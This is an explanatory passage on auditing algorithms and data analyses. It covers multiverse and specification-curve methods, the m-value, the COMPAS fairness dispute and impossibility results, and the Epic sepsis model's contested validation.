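In the hiring example, each choice always moves the ratio by the same amount, but the effects are less regular in real systems. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) used US census survey data to build models that predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They scored each model's fairness across racial groups by the "equalized odds difference". This measure uses two rates for each group: the share of people with public coverage whom the model correctly identifies, and the share of people without it whom the model wrongly marks as having it. The score is the larger of the two gaps between groups, so 0 means equal treatment by this measure and 1 is the largest possible gap.

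Simson and colleagues first varied nine choices that a developer makes, such as the type of model and whether to group ages into bands. This gave 61,440 combinations, and the fairness scores covered the whole range from 0 to 1. Accuracy was only weakly related to fairness, which suggests that developers could often make a model fairer without losing much accuracy.

Fairness scores depended most on how developers divided their data between training the model and testing it, a choice few people would think to argue about. They can divide it purely at random, or keep the proportion of insured people or of each racial group the same in both parts. This choice alone accounted for 37.5% of the variation in fairness scores. Its interaction with the cutoff accounted for another 31%, and the cutoff by itself for 8%. A cutoff that singled out 10% of people produced the least fair models under one way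 of dividing the data and, on average, the fairest under the others. An analyst who varied one choice at a time could easily have missed this reversal.

In the second part of the study, which is closer to an auditor's job, Simson and colleagues changed only how they evaluated each model, not the model or its predictions. They compared every racial group separately or combined everyone outside the largest group, kept or dropped certain groups, and tested on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as residents of Los Angeles or US citizens. These choices give 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same model. For 94.51% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the main method and a perfect 0 under another. Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for exploiting this variation to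 make a model look fair.

I would expect careful auditors to disagree much less than that.

Simson and colleagues strongly discourage dropping groups, and testing a national system only in Los Angeles is hard to defend. Some groups were also tiny (the smallest made up about 0.01% of the training data), and when the score depends on the two most different groups, a few people can move it close to 1. The 94.51% figure is better evidence of how far a dishonest evaluator could move the score than of how far two honest evaluators would differ.

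Running every combination can take a lot of computation, but it may not be necessary. When Simson and colleagues analyzed a random 1% of their 61,440 results, their estimates of how much each choice mattered were almost the same as with the full set (correlation 0.996). They ranked the minor choices much less accurately from the small sample, but those choices matter less to an auditor looking for whatever reverses the verdict.

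*Making Uncertainty Visible* (Linde, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends these methods to other uses of AI, with multiverse analyses of three published social science studies that used computational methods, including machine learning. One study had found that news outlets cover China more in countries that trade more with it. All 144 specifications for that study gave a positive estimate, although some were too uncertain to rule out zero. The paper also recommends reporting specifications that crash or fail to produce an estimate, which published papers usually leave out. This advice makes sense for AI audits too, because the runs that crash may be the ones with the hardest tasks.

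Bertran and colleagues built their specification curves from the choices AI analysts made, not from a list of options written beforehand. On the voter survey, the plot linked the spread of results to choices such as the number of covariates and whether to combine different election years. This approach can find specifications that no single expert would have thought of. Someone still has to decide which are reasonable, which Bertran and colleagues describe as a persistent problem for all methods of this kind.

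### Who decides what is defensible

Simonsohn and colleagues accept that only an expert can draw up the list of specifications, and that experts will draw up different ones. They argue that the curve is still useful because it separates two types of disagreement. In the first, two analysts would accept nearly all of each other's specifications but happened to report different ones. Their full curves will look much alike, and most of the disagreement will disappear. In the second, analysts reject each other's specifications as invalid. Running more specifications won't resolve their disagreement, because it is about theory or statistics.

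In *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse*, Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021) say that analysts can safely combine options on the same curve if they are equivalent, meaning that they measure the same thing about equally well and estimate the same effect with similar precision. Options are non-equivalent if there is good reason to think that one is better or that they answer different questions. The analyst should then use the better one or analyze them separately. When nobody knows whether the options are equivalent, Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend separate, openly exploratory analyses.

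In the hiring audit, the two ways of handling repeat applications are probably equivalent. The two cutoffs are non-equivalent once the employer has picked one. Incomplete applications are an uncertain case, because leaving them out would hide part of the problem if something about the tool makes women more likely to give up halfway.

Del Giudice and Gangestad used simulated data to show that ignoring these distinctions can hide a real effect. They generated 300 imaginary patients whose inflammation made them more depressed, with a true effect of 0.20 in standardized units. Then they combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation, 16 sets of covariates and four rules for outliers, making 1,216 specifications. The median estimate was 0.01 and only 27% of the results were significant, so anyone who trusted the typical result would have concluded that inflammation has no effect.

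Much of the trouble came from fatigue, which half of the covariate sets included. In the simulation, both inflammation and depression cause fatigue. Among equally tired patients, those with less inflammation are more likely to be depressed, because something else must explain their tiredness. Holding fatigue constant therefore creates a spurious negative link between inflammation and depression, which offsets the real positive one. Del Giudice and Gangestad kept only the choices they could justify, which eliminated about 99% of the specifications and left two sets of six, one for each plausible view of fatigue's role.

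A longer list of specifications is not necessarily more thorough. With five two-way choices, each with one clearly better option, only 1 of the 32 possible specifications uses the better option every time. A company could bury an unfavourable result among hundreds of weak specifications and present the whole set as a robustness check.

Something similar may have happened innocently in political science. Rohrer and colleagues describe a 2025 multiverse analysis by Ganslmeier and Vlandas whose results varied widely. Auspurg reanalyzed it and argued that many of the models were no longer justified once she had fixed a clear target quantity, and that those models had produced much of the variation.

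Rohrer and colleagues think the distinction between equivalent and non-equivalent options is sensible in theory but hard to apply. Social scientists are often unsure what causes what, so many choices will be uncertain ones. An analyst who has already seen the results could also label options as equivalent whenever that supports the preferred conclusion. Del Giudice and Gangestad answer that analysts must justify each classification in detail, with evidence or theory. Linde and colleagues want analysts to preregister the important combinations, because choosing them is itself an analytic choice. Auditors could do both, and they would agree on a list of combinations much more easily before anyone knew which specifications the system fails.

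### Two curves about teenagers and screens

A dispute about teenagers' use of technology shows how two groups can apply the same method to the same data and still disagree. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski published a specification curve analysis of three surveys covering 355,358 adolescents in the United States and Britain. They found that teenagers who used more digital technology had slightly lower well-being, but that technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation, which they concluded was too little to justify a policy change. In *Improving Transparency*, a chapter of her doctoral thesis, Orben explains that preregistration was not a general solution, because these datasets are increasingly easy to get and researchers can't convincingly show that they haven't already looked at the data.

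In 2022, Jean Twenge, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues reproduced the original results and then changed the list of specifications. They analyzed social media separately from television and other screen time, and girls separately from boys. They removed covariates that might be part of how technology does harm, and gave the well-being scales equal weight so that one scale with many parts would not dominate. For girls and social media, the median standardized coefficients were between −0.11 and −0.24, compared with −0.01 to −0.04 in the original. They concluded that the link was substantial.

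Some of these changes are easy to defend. One of the American surveys had only two questions about technology, and one was about television. One of the British questions was whether the teenager owned a computer. Combining such measures is reasonable for studying technology in general, but it reveals little about social media. The original covariates also included how close teenagers were to their parents. If heavy use of social media damages that relationship, holding it constant will hide some of the harm.

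Del Giudice and Gangestad also objected that many of the original well-being measures were too crude. More than 15,000 of them used only some of the questions from longer questionnaires. For one 25-question scale, they estimate that a single question has a reliability of about 0.14, compared with 0.80 for the full scale. (Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that is signal, not noise.) Correlations shrink with the square root of reliability, so a correlation of 0.10 using the full scale would fall to about 0.04 using one question. Thousands of specifications like this would pull the median towards zero.

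The second curve isn't neutral, though, because Twenge and colleagues wrote their list after the original results were public and drew attention to the group and the activity with a strong link. Both analyses are also correlational, so neither can show that social media makes teenagers unhappy.

Rohrer and colleagues use this case to show that a multiverse analysis often fails to persuade people who disagree about what belongs in it. The analysis still narrowed the argument to a short list of choices, because both sides could get the same numbers from the same specifications. Several of those choices amount to asking different questions. Someone considering a rule about social media, for example, should give more weight to the specifications that measure social media. An auditor faces the same issue when a seller reports that a hiring tool is fair on average across all jobs and a critic reports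 that it is unfair to women applying for one of them.

### The m-value

A reader who sees one reported result may want to know how unusual it is among the results that other defensible analyses would have given. Miao and colleagues propose a number for this, the m-value (short for "multiverse value"). A p-value keeps the analysis fixed and asks how often chance in the data would produce a result at least as extreme. The m-value keeps the data fixed and asks how often a different analysis would. If $t_0$ is the reported result and $T$ is the result of an analysis drawn at random from the defensible ones, then

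$$m = 2 \times \min\{\Pr(T \le t_0),\ \Pr(T \ge t_0)\}$$

The m-value includes a factor of 2 because a result can be unusually high or unusually low. In the hiring audit, only one of the eight specifications gives a ratio of 0.89 or more, so an auditor who reported 0.89 would have an m-value of 2 × 1/8 = 0.25. An auditor who reported 0.82, in the middle of the list, would have an m-value of 1. None of these results could score below 0.25, so eight specifications are too few for the measure to be much use.

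Miao and colleagues used AI analysts to get thousands of specifications, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They took every model that the analysts in their immigration experiment had fitted, including those the analysts chose not to report, and added the models of 20 more analysts with no stated belief. An AI reviewer then removed models with major errors, leaving 4,392. The procedure cost about $100, far less than organizing dozens of human teams.

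The middle 95% of the defensible results ran from a z of −5.3, a strongly significant negative effect, to 2.9, a significant positive one. Measured as effect sizes, this range was about 2.8 times as wide as the average 95% confidence interval from a single analysis, so the choice of analysis created more uncertainty on this question than sampling did.

Miao and colleagues then calculated m-values for 897 results that 42 human teams had reported on the same question. Of these, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the results had been like random draws from the AI analysts' models. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the AI analysts. One team reported a z of −12.2, which would normally look like overwhelming evidence, but its m-value was 0.03, meaning that only about 1.5% of the AI analysts' models gave a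 result that low or lower (the m-value doubles this share).

Miao and colleagues see this pattern as consistent with substantial selective reporting. That is plausible, but so are other explanations. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of model that the AI analysts never tried, and some of these may look extreme only because the comparison set has nothing like them. The 897 results also came from 42 teams, so a few teams with unusual methods could account for many of the extreme results.

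A low m-value doesn't show that a result is wrong, either. If most analysts make the same mistake, one who avoids it will look like an outlier. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's simulation, the true effect was 0.20, and an estimate of 0.21 was at the 99th percentile of the 1,216 specifications. An analyst who reported that estimate would have had an m-value of about 0.02, even though the estimate was almost exactly right.

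The m-value also depends on which analyses count as defensible, which an AI reviewer decided here. In a sample of 40 analyses, the reviewer agreed with most human experts on 28. The beliefs and prompts given to the AI analysts also affect the m-value. Changing the model and software made little difference in one test, where the two versions agreed in 93% of cases on whether the m-value was below 0.05, though two versions can agree because they share blind spots.

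Miao and colleagues suggest using the same approach for evaluations of AI models, where the choices include which benchmark to run and which score to report. A regulator could then check whether an auditor's result is typical of those the auditor might have got from other tests. This would probably cost much more than the immigration exercise, because changing the benchmark means running the AI system again. In the immigration exercise, each new specification only meant fitting another statistical model to existing data, for about 1.6 cents.

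## The choice of fairness measure in the COMPAS dispute

The two sides in the dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, examined the same people, scores and arrest records but chose different measures of fairness.

COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is risk-assessment software made by Northpointe, now called equivant. In Broward County, Florida, most people answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive in jail. The software then rates their risk of reoffending, of violence and of missing court, each on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 are low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The county uses the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. The questionnaire has 137 items, but according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of them assess defendants' needs and don't affect the risk scores.

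### ProPublica's finding

ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, published in May 2016, reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The reporters obtained two years of scores through a public records request, kept the people scored before trial, and matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth. They counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending because Northpointe's guide gave that period for the score's predictions. They combined the medium and high labels into one "higher risk" group because, according to the guide, both attract more interest from supervision agencies than low scores do.

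This left 7,214 people, of whom 6,150 were Black or white.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, higher risk | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low risk | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51.4% | 39.4% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 44.8% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate (FNR) | 28.0% | 47.7% |
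| Positive predictive value (PPV) | 63.0% | 59.1% |

The base rate is the share of a group that reoffended. The other percentages each divide one of the counts by a different total:

- The FPR is the share of people who did not reoffend but got the higher-risk label. For Black defendants, it is 805 out of 990 + 805.
- The FNR is the share of people who reoffended but got the low-risk label, or 532 out of 532 + 1,369.
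- The PPV is the share of people with the higher-risk label who went on to reoffend, or 1,369 out of 805 + 1,369.

ProPublica based its conclusion largely on the false positive and false negative rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as similar white defendants to get the higher-risk label, and white defendants who reoffended were much more likely than Black ones to get the low-risk label. ProPublica also ran a regression comparing defendants of similar age, sex and criminal record who had the same outcome over the next two years, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher-risk label.

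### Two rejections

Northpointe, the tool's developer, rejected ProPublica's verdict in a 37-page analysis. equivant's *Response to ProPublica* summarizes the company's case. Northpointe argued that ProPublica's statistics ignored the two groups' different base rates, and that with the correct statistics the scores were equally accurate for both. It preferred the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of defendants labeled higher-risk who reoffend, because a judge who sees that label wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. The PPV was about 60% for both groups. Statisticians say that a tool has predictive parity when its PPV is equal across groups.

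Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp published a second rejection, *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, in September 2016. They worked at a university, a research institute and the federal courts' administrative office, and said they were not promoting COMPAS, so the dispute was between independent auditors as well as between an auditor and a developer. They took their definition of bias from the professional standards for educational and psychological tests, under which a test is biased if the same score predicts different outcomes for different groups.

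They found no racial bias by that standard. Among defendants with a high-risk label, 75% of Black defendants and 73% of white defendants were rearrested. The figures were 56% and 53% for medium risk, and 35% and 29% for low risk. At every level, Black defendants were slightly more likely to be rearrested than white defendants with the same label, a difference in the opposite direction from the bias ProPublica reported. Flores and colleagues also found that a randomly chosen reoffender had a higher score than a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70% of the time among Black defendants and 69% of the time among white defendants.

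"False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses," a rejoinder to ProPublica, nevertheless contains the disparity that ProPublica reported. In its slightly smaller sample, the false positive rate was 42% for Black defendants and 22% for white defendants. The paper objects to treating these figures as evidence of bias, and argues that an analyst who reduces three risk levels to two should try both ways of doing it. When medium risk was grouped with low, the false positive rates fell to 14% and 5%. The gap shrank from 20 percentage points to 9, but the rate for Black defendants went from about twice the white rate to about three times. Whether the stricter cutoff makes COMPAS fairer therefore depends partly on whether the rates are compared by difference or by ratio.

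Flores and colleagues also criticized ProPublica's statistical practice. In one analysis, ProPublica had concluded from a p-value of 0.057 that the scores worked differently for the two groups. Flores and colleagues pointed out that this is above even the usual threshold of 0.05, and that the threshold should probably be much stricter for a sample of more than 10,000 people. They were right, but ProPublica's figures for the FPR and FNR don't depend on that result.

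They also objected that ProPublica had tested the reoffending scale on people awaiting trial, although Northpointe had designed it for people on probation or parole. ProPublica explained in a technical reply to Northpointe that it chose this group because Broward County mainly used the scores before trial. An auditor's choice of group therefore depends on whether the audit covers the product as designed or as used.

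### ProPublica's technical reply

Northpointe had accused ProPublica of inflating the false positive rate by counting medium scores as higher risk. ProPublica answered that counting only high scores made the disparity larger, because Black non-reoffenders were three times as likely as white ones to be labeled high risk. The one mistake it conceded was overlapping time periods for four of 10,985 people in an analysis of violent crime, and it said removing them would not change the results.

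ProPublica's answer on base rates was weaker. It said that its regression had already adjusted for reoffending. But holding reoffending constant means comparing reoffenders with each other and non-reoffenders with each other, as the false positive and false negative rates already do. This doesn't remove the effect of unequal base rates on those comparisons, although the regression's other variables may remove some of it.

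ProPublica also cited likelihood ratios, which divide the share of reoffenders who get the higher-risk label by the share of non-reoffenders who do. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica concluded from this that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. But its own table shows that 63% of Black defendants with a higher score reoffended, compared with 59% of white defendants. The likelihood ratio measures how much the label raises the odds of reoffending. The label raises the odds more for white defendants, from 0.65 to 1.45, but the odds for Black defendants are higher both before the label (1.06) and after it (1.70).

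### One equation for both sides

The base rate, PPV, FNR and FPR all come from the same four counts, so they constrain one another. Take a group of $N$ people with base rate $p$. The number who reoffend is $Np$, and the tool correctly labels a share $1-FNR$ of them higher risk, so the number of true positives is

$$TP = Np(1-FNR).$$

By definition, the PPV is true positives divided by all positives, $TP/(TP+FP)$. Rearranging this gives the number of false positives:

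$$FP = TP \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV}.$$

The FPR is $FP$ divided by the $N(1-p)$ people who did not reoffend. Substituting for $FP$ and $TP$, the $N$ cancels and leaves

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-PPV}{PPV} \times (1-FNR).$$

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, used this equation to explain the dispute. With ProPublica's figures it gives

$$\text{Black defendants: } 1.059 \times 0.588 \times 0.720 = 0.448$$

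$$\text{White defendants: } 0.649 \times 0.691 \times 0.523 = 0.235$$

These are the FPRs that ProPublica reported, calculated using the PPVs that Northpointe relied on. The counts that Flores and colleagues published also fit the equation, giving 0.42 and 0.22. The equation only rearranges definitions, so any correctly counted table will satisfy it. The check shows that the two sides could agree on every count and still disagree about bias, but it can't show which side chose the better measure.

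Under the same equation, if the PPV and FNR had been identical for the two groups, the difference in base rates alone would still have made the FPR for Black defendants 1.059/0.649 = 1.63 times the FPR for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.91 because the higher FNR for white defendants raised the ratio more than the slightly higher PPV for Black defendants lowered it.

### The impossibility result

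Chouldechova concluded that if two groups have different base rates but the same PPV, and some people labelled higher risk don't reoffend, then the FPR and FNR cannot both be equal across the groups. Changing the cutoff doesn't avoid this, because the equation holds at every cutoff.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that 70% of the people in each group who get a score of 0.7 reoffend, and likewise for other scores. The second and third require that reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and that non-reoffenders do too. ProPublica complained that COMPAS violated the conditions on averages, while ProPublica's critics replied that COMPAS was calibrated.

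A few lines of algebra show why the conditions conflict. If a score is calibrated, its average in a group must equal the group's base rate $p$. Suppose that reoffenders average $x$ in both groups and non-reoffenders average $y$. Then

$$p = px + (1-p)y, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{y}{1-x}.$$

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same too. The one exception is perfect prediction, where every reoffender gets a score of 1 and everyone else gets a 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that nearly meeting all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. Their result applies to any method of assigning scores, including a judge's estimates.

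The result doesn't rule out smaller disparities in Broward, but reducing one involves a trade-off. Chouldechova calculated that if the PPV for Black defendants were held at the white figure of 59%, lowering their FPR to the white level would raise their FNR to about 70%, so COMPAS would miss most of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.

Another option is to let the PPVs differ, for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. Suppose both groups had the error rates of ProPublica's whole sample, an FPR of 32% and an FNR of 37%. Among defendants labeled higher risk, about 67% of Black defendants and 56% of white defendants would then reoffend. A judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race.

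### An error in the two-year sample

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), both sides were right because they were measuring different things. That is a fair summary of the argument over measures, but both sides also overlooked a mistake in the data.

Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, plotted the defendants by the date of their COMPAS assessment. ProPublica's criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so nobody assessed after 1 April 2014 could have been followed for two full years. ProPublica dropped these people if they had not reoffended but kept them if they had, so the sample wrongly included 998 reoffenders. Removing them lowered the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1% to 36.2%.

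| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| PPV | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |
| FNR | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| FPR | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |

The FPR could not change, because it depends only on people who did not reoffend, and the correction removed none of them. The FNR could have changed, but the extra reoffenders had nearly the same mix of labels as the others (62% had a higher-risk label, compared with 63%). The PPV had to fall, because the correction removed true positives but no false positives.

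So the error left ProPublica's main finding intact but affected the PPVs, the figures its critics preferred. Correcting it widened the gap between the PPVs from about 4 percentage points to 6. An auditor who insisted on strict predictive parity might now fail COMPAS, but the reason would be that a higher-risk label understates the risk of Black defendants relative to white ones. The base rates remained unequal, so the impossibility result still applies.

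Barenstein notes that neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues spotted the mistake, although both were looking for faults in ProPublica's work. They had started from the finished data file, where every record looks normal. Other researchers had also used the file widely. Because all these analyses shared the same data, their agreement about the base rates was not evidence that the rates were right.

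### The argument about age

In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) challenged ProPublica's regression, which was meant to show that race mattered even among similar defendants. They started with the formula in Northpointe's guide, which lowers a defendant's score by a fixed amount for each year of age. If that were the real formula, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line. In the Broward data, however, the lowest general risk scores fall by about 0.056 points a year up to age 33, 0.032 from there to 50, and 0.021 after that.

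Rudin and colleagues concluded that ProPublica's regression was invalid because it assumed a straight-line effect of age. The Black defendants were younger, with a median age of 27 compared with 33 for white defendants, so a regression that gets the effect of age wrong may show some of it as an effect of race.

ProPublica's published regression, however, sorts defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45) instead of using a straight-line term for age. The objection still applies, but less strongly, because the bands are wide. On the curve that Rudin and colleagues fitted, a 27-year-old scores about 0.34 points more than an otherwise identical 33-year-old. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives the scale as about −3 to 3. The regression treats the two defendants as the same age. Some of the 45% figure could therefore be due to age, but the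 published results don't show how much.

Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of age's effect from each COMPAS score, then tried to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. Adding race barely helped, lowering the typical error from 0.520 to 0.506 in their most accurate type of model. They hypothesized that COMPAS depends on race weakly at most, once age and criminal history are known. This evidence is far from proof, because they had none of the answers to the COMPAS questions on work, education and drug use, and their models explained the remainder poorly. They acknowledged that outsiders could not verify their assumptions.

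Their simplest test, which is more persuasive, used a rule that predicts rearrest for everyone aged 24 or under and for nobody else. By ProPublica's measures this rule is unfair too, with an FPR about 10 percentage points higher for Black defendants and an FNR about 10 points higher for white defendants. A rule can therefore produce unequal error rates without using race. But the disparities for COMPAS were about twice as large, so age alone doesn't account for them. Chouldechova found that a gap in FPRs remained even among defendants with few or no prior offences.

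Whether to adjust for age is partly a question of values, like the choice of covariates in the red-card study. People who think it legitimate to detain someone partly for being young will want to compare defendants of the same age, while those who disagree will object that the adjustment hides a disadvantage that falls more heavily on Black defendants.

Northpointe replied that the formula in its guide was an informal description for practitioners. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, took this as a sign that the company may transform age in a way the guide doesn't mention. Northpointe could settle this by publishing the real formula. Rudin and colleagues also credited ProPublica for releasing its data and code, without which they could not have found the flaws in its analysis.

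### Arrests and offences

All these analyses use arrests as a stand-in for crimes. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that the police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so many people recorded as not reoffending may have reoffended without being caught. If the police catch a larger share of reoffenders in one group, the recorded base rates will differ even if behaviour doesn't. For example, if 60% of each group reoffended, and the police arrested 86% of the Black reoffenders and 66% of the white ones, the recorded base rates would be about 52% and 40%, close to those in ProPublica's table.

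Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in Broward. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) accepts that the COMPAS data contain no reliable ground truth, and uses them only to compare technical methods. The impossibility result still holds for arrests, whatever explains the difference in arrest rates. But calibration would be a much weaker defence of COMPAS if the scores were accurately predicting arrests that reflected unequal policing.

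More recent reanalyses have the same limitation. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) applied three methods of causal inference to the COMPAS data and estimated racial bias at 12% to 19%. Any fault in the records would affect all three estimates, just as the 486 red-card specifications shared any fault in their data. *The Biased Algorithm* (2019) used ProPublica's data to compare Hispanic with non-Hispanic defendants and reported a disparate impact on Hispanics, whom the original dispute had largely ignored.

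### Which error matters more, and to whom

The equation can be proved with algebra, and anyone can reproduce Barenstein's correction from public files, but neither helps a county decide which error to reduce.

The main risk to a defendant who would not reoffend is a false positive. Chouldechova calculated the effect of unequal error rates under a simple policy that gives everyone with a higher-risk label a longer penalty. If the label added 12 months, then among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would on average serve 12 × (0.448 − 0.235), or about 2.6 months, more than white defendants, even if PPVs were equal.

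A false negative largely harms the next victim. Chouldechova cites estimates that a false negative costs between 2.6 and 15 times as much as a false positive, which would favour labelling more people higher risk. Judges need a given score to mean the same thing for every defendant, which is an argument for calibration. If a higher-risk label led to drug treatment or help finding work, people wrongly labelled lower risk would miss out, and they were disproportionately white.

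A standard test can give opposite results depending on which label it treats as favourable. *Ensuring Fairness with Transparent Auditing of Quantitative Bias in AI Systems* (2024) applied a range of fairness measures to the COMPAS data. COMPAS failed several but passed the test for disparate impact, a ratio of selection rates like the one in the hiring audit. It passed because the test treated the high-risk label as the favourable result. In ProPublica's table, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants got the higher-risk label, a ratio of 1.69, which is well above a minimum of 0.80. If the low-risk label is treated as favourable instead, the rates are 41% and 65%, and the ratio is 0.63, which fails.

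The effect on defendants also depends on what judges do with the scores. Bahl, Topaz and colleagues, in *Algorithms in Judges' Hands*, examined more than 10,000 Broward court records from before and after the county adopted COMPAS. Judges became much less likely to confine people with low-risk scores and much more likely to confine those with high-risk scores. Overall, confinement fell for both Black and white defendants, but the gap between them widened. Whether a county counts this as a success could depend on whether it mainly wanted to confine fewer people or to narrow the racial gap. Because the study compares two periods, other changes in the courts may explain part of either result.

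## The choice of records and time period

The mistake over dates in the COMPAS data did not change ProPublica's main finding. Records and dates mattered more in disputes over a hospital warning system, a driver-assistance system and Facebook's news feed. For the driver-assistance system, they determined whether crashes were reported to have fallen by almost 40% or risen by 59%.

### Epic's sepsis model

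Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which supplies patient-record software to a large share of American hospitals, released a model that predicts which patients will develop sepsis. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour and alerts staff when the score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

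*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Epic's own analysis, at three sites, the model's AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) was between 0.76 and 0.83. Flores and colleagues used the same measure for COMPAS. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model gets 1, and random scores get 0.5.

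Suppose a model scores five patients on a ward for sepsis risk. Three never develop sepsis, and their highest scores are 2, 4 and 7. The other two do, and their highest scores are 8 and 9. There are six ways to pair a patient who has sepsis with one who doesn't, and the patient with sepsis has the higher score in all six, so the AUROC is 1. But suppose the two patients with sepsis reached 8 and 9 only after a doctor had ordered antibiotics, and their highest scores before then were 5 and 3. The 5 is higher than two of the other patients' scores and the 3 is higher than one, which makes three pairs out of six and an AUROC of 0.5, no better than chance. Two auditors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the model if only one of them included scores recorded after the antibiotics were ordered.

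Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and got an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%), although it raised alerts for 18% of all patients.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained the gap in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan researchers used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Singh thought Epic's definition was imprecise and of little clinical use, though he didn't accuse the company of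 getting its analysis wrong.

The two sides also interpreted one result differently. The model had flagged 183 patients with sepsis who did not get antibiotics promptly. The Michigan researchers pointed out that this was only 7% of the sepsis cases. Epic replied that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom doctors would otherwise have missed, as Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

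### Predictions made after doctors already suspected sepsis

The Michigan figure of 0.63 may have been too high. Doctors often start treating sepsis before the patient meets the formal criteria, and the model's inputs include antibiotics. A score can therefore rise because a doctor already suspects sepsis, and the resulting alert gives that doctor no new information.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters. They took 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis, and found the time of each patient's first order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. (Doctors often order the last two when they suspect sepsis.) In 85% of the sepsis cases, an order of this kind came before the patient met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues then calculated the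 model's accuracy with three different cut-off times:

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the earliest cut-off, the model did slightly worse than chance. Of the patients it flagged, 5% had sepsis, compared with 4.9% of all patients, so an alert gave almost no information about whether a patient had sepsis.

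Some of the drop occurs simply because hospitals know less about a patient early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple model that ignored doctors' orders and relied on information such as vital signs and past visits. Its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. That 0.09 drop is more than half of the 0.15 drop for Epic's model, so the lack of early information could account for more than half of Epic's model's drop. An order is also only a rough sign of what a doctor was thinking.

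Even so, the moment a patient meets the formal criteria is a poor cutoff for counting a model's predictions. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries of eight real cases and chose when to start antibiotics. On average, they chose a time 7.0 hours before the patient met a widely used definition of sepsis. A model could flag a patient several hours before that point and still be too late to help.

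This finding relied on the time stamp on each order, which Michigan already had in its records. Even so, no one published the comparison until about six years after the model's release.

Some hospitals reported good results with the same model. *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool* (Cull, Brevetta and colleagues, 2023) compared one hospital before and after it started using the scores for screening, and found that the odds of a sepsis-related death were 44% lower afterwards. When Becker's Hospital Review covered the Michigan research in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, Epic's spokesperson pointed to favourable studies from organizations with different workflows.

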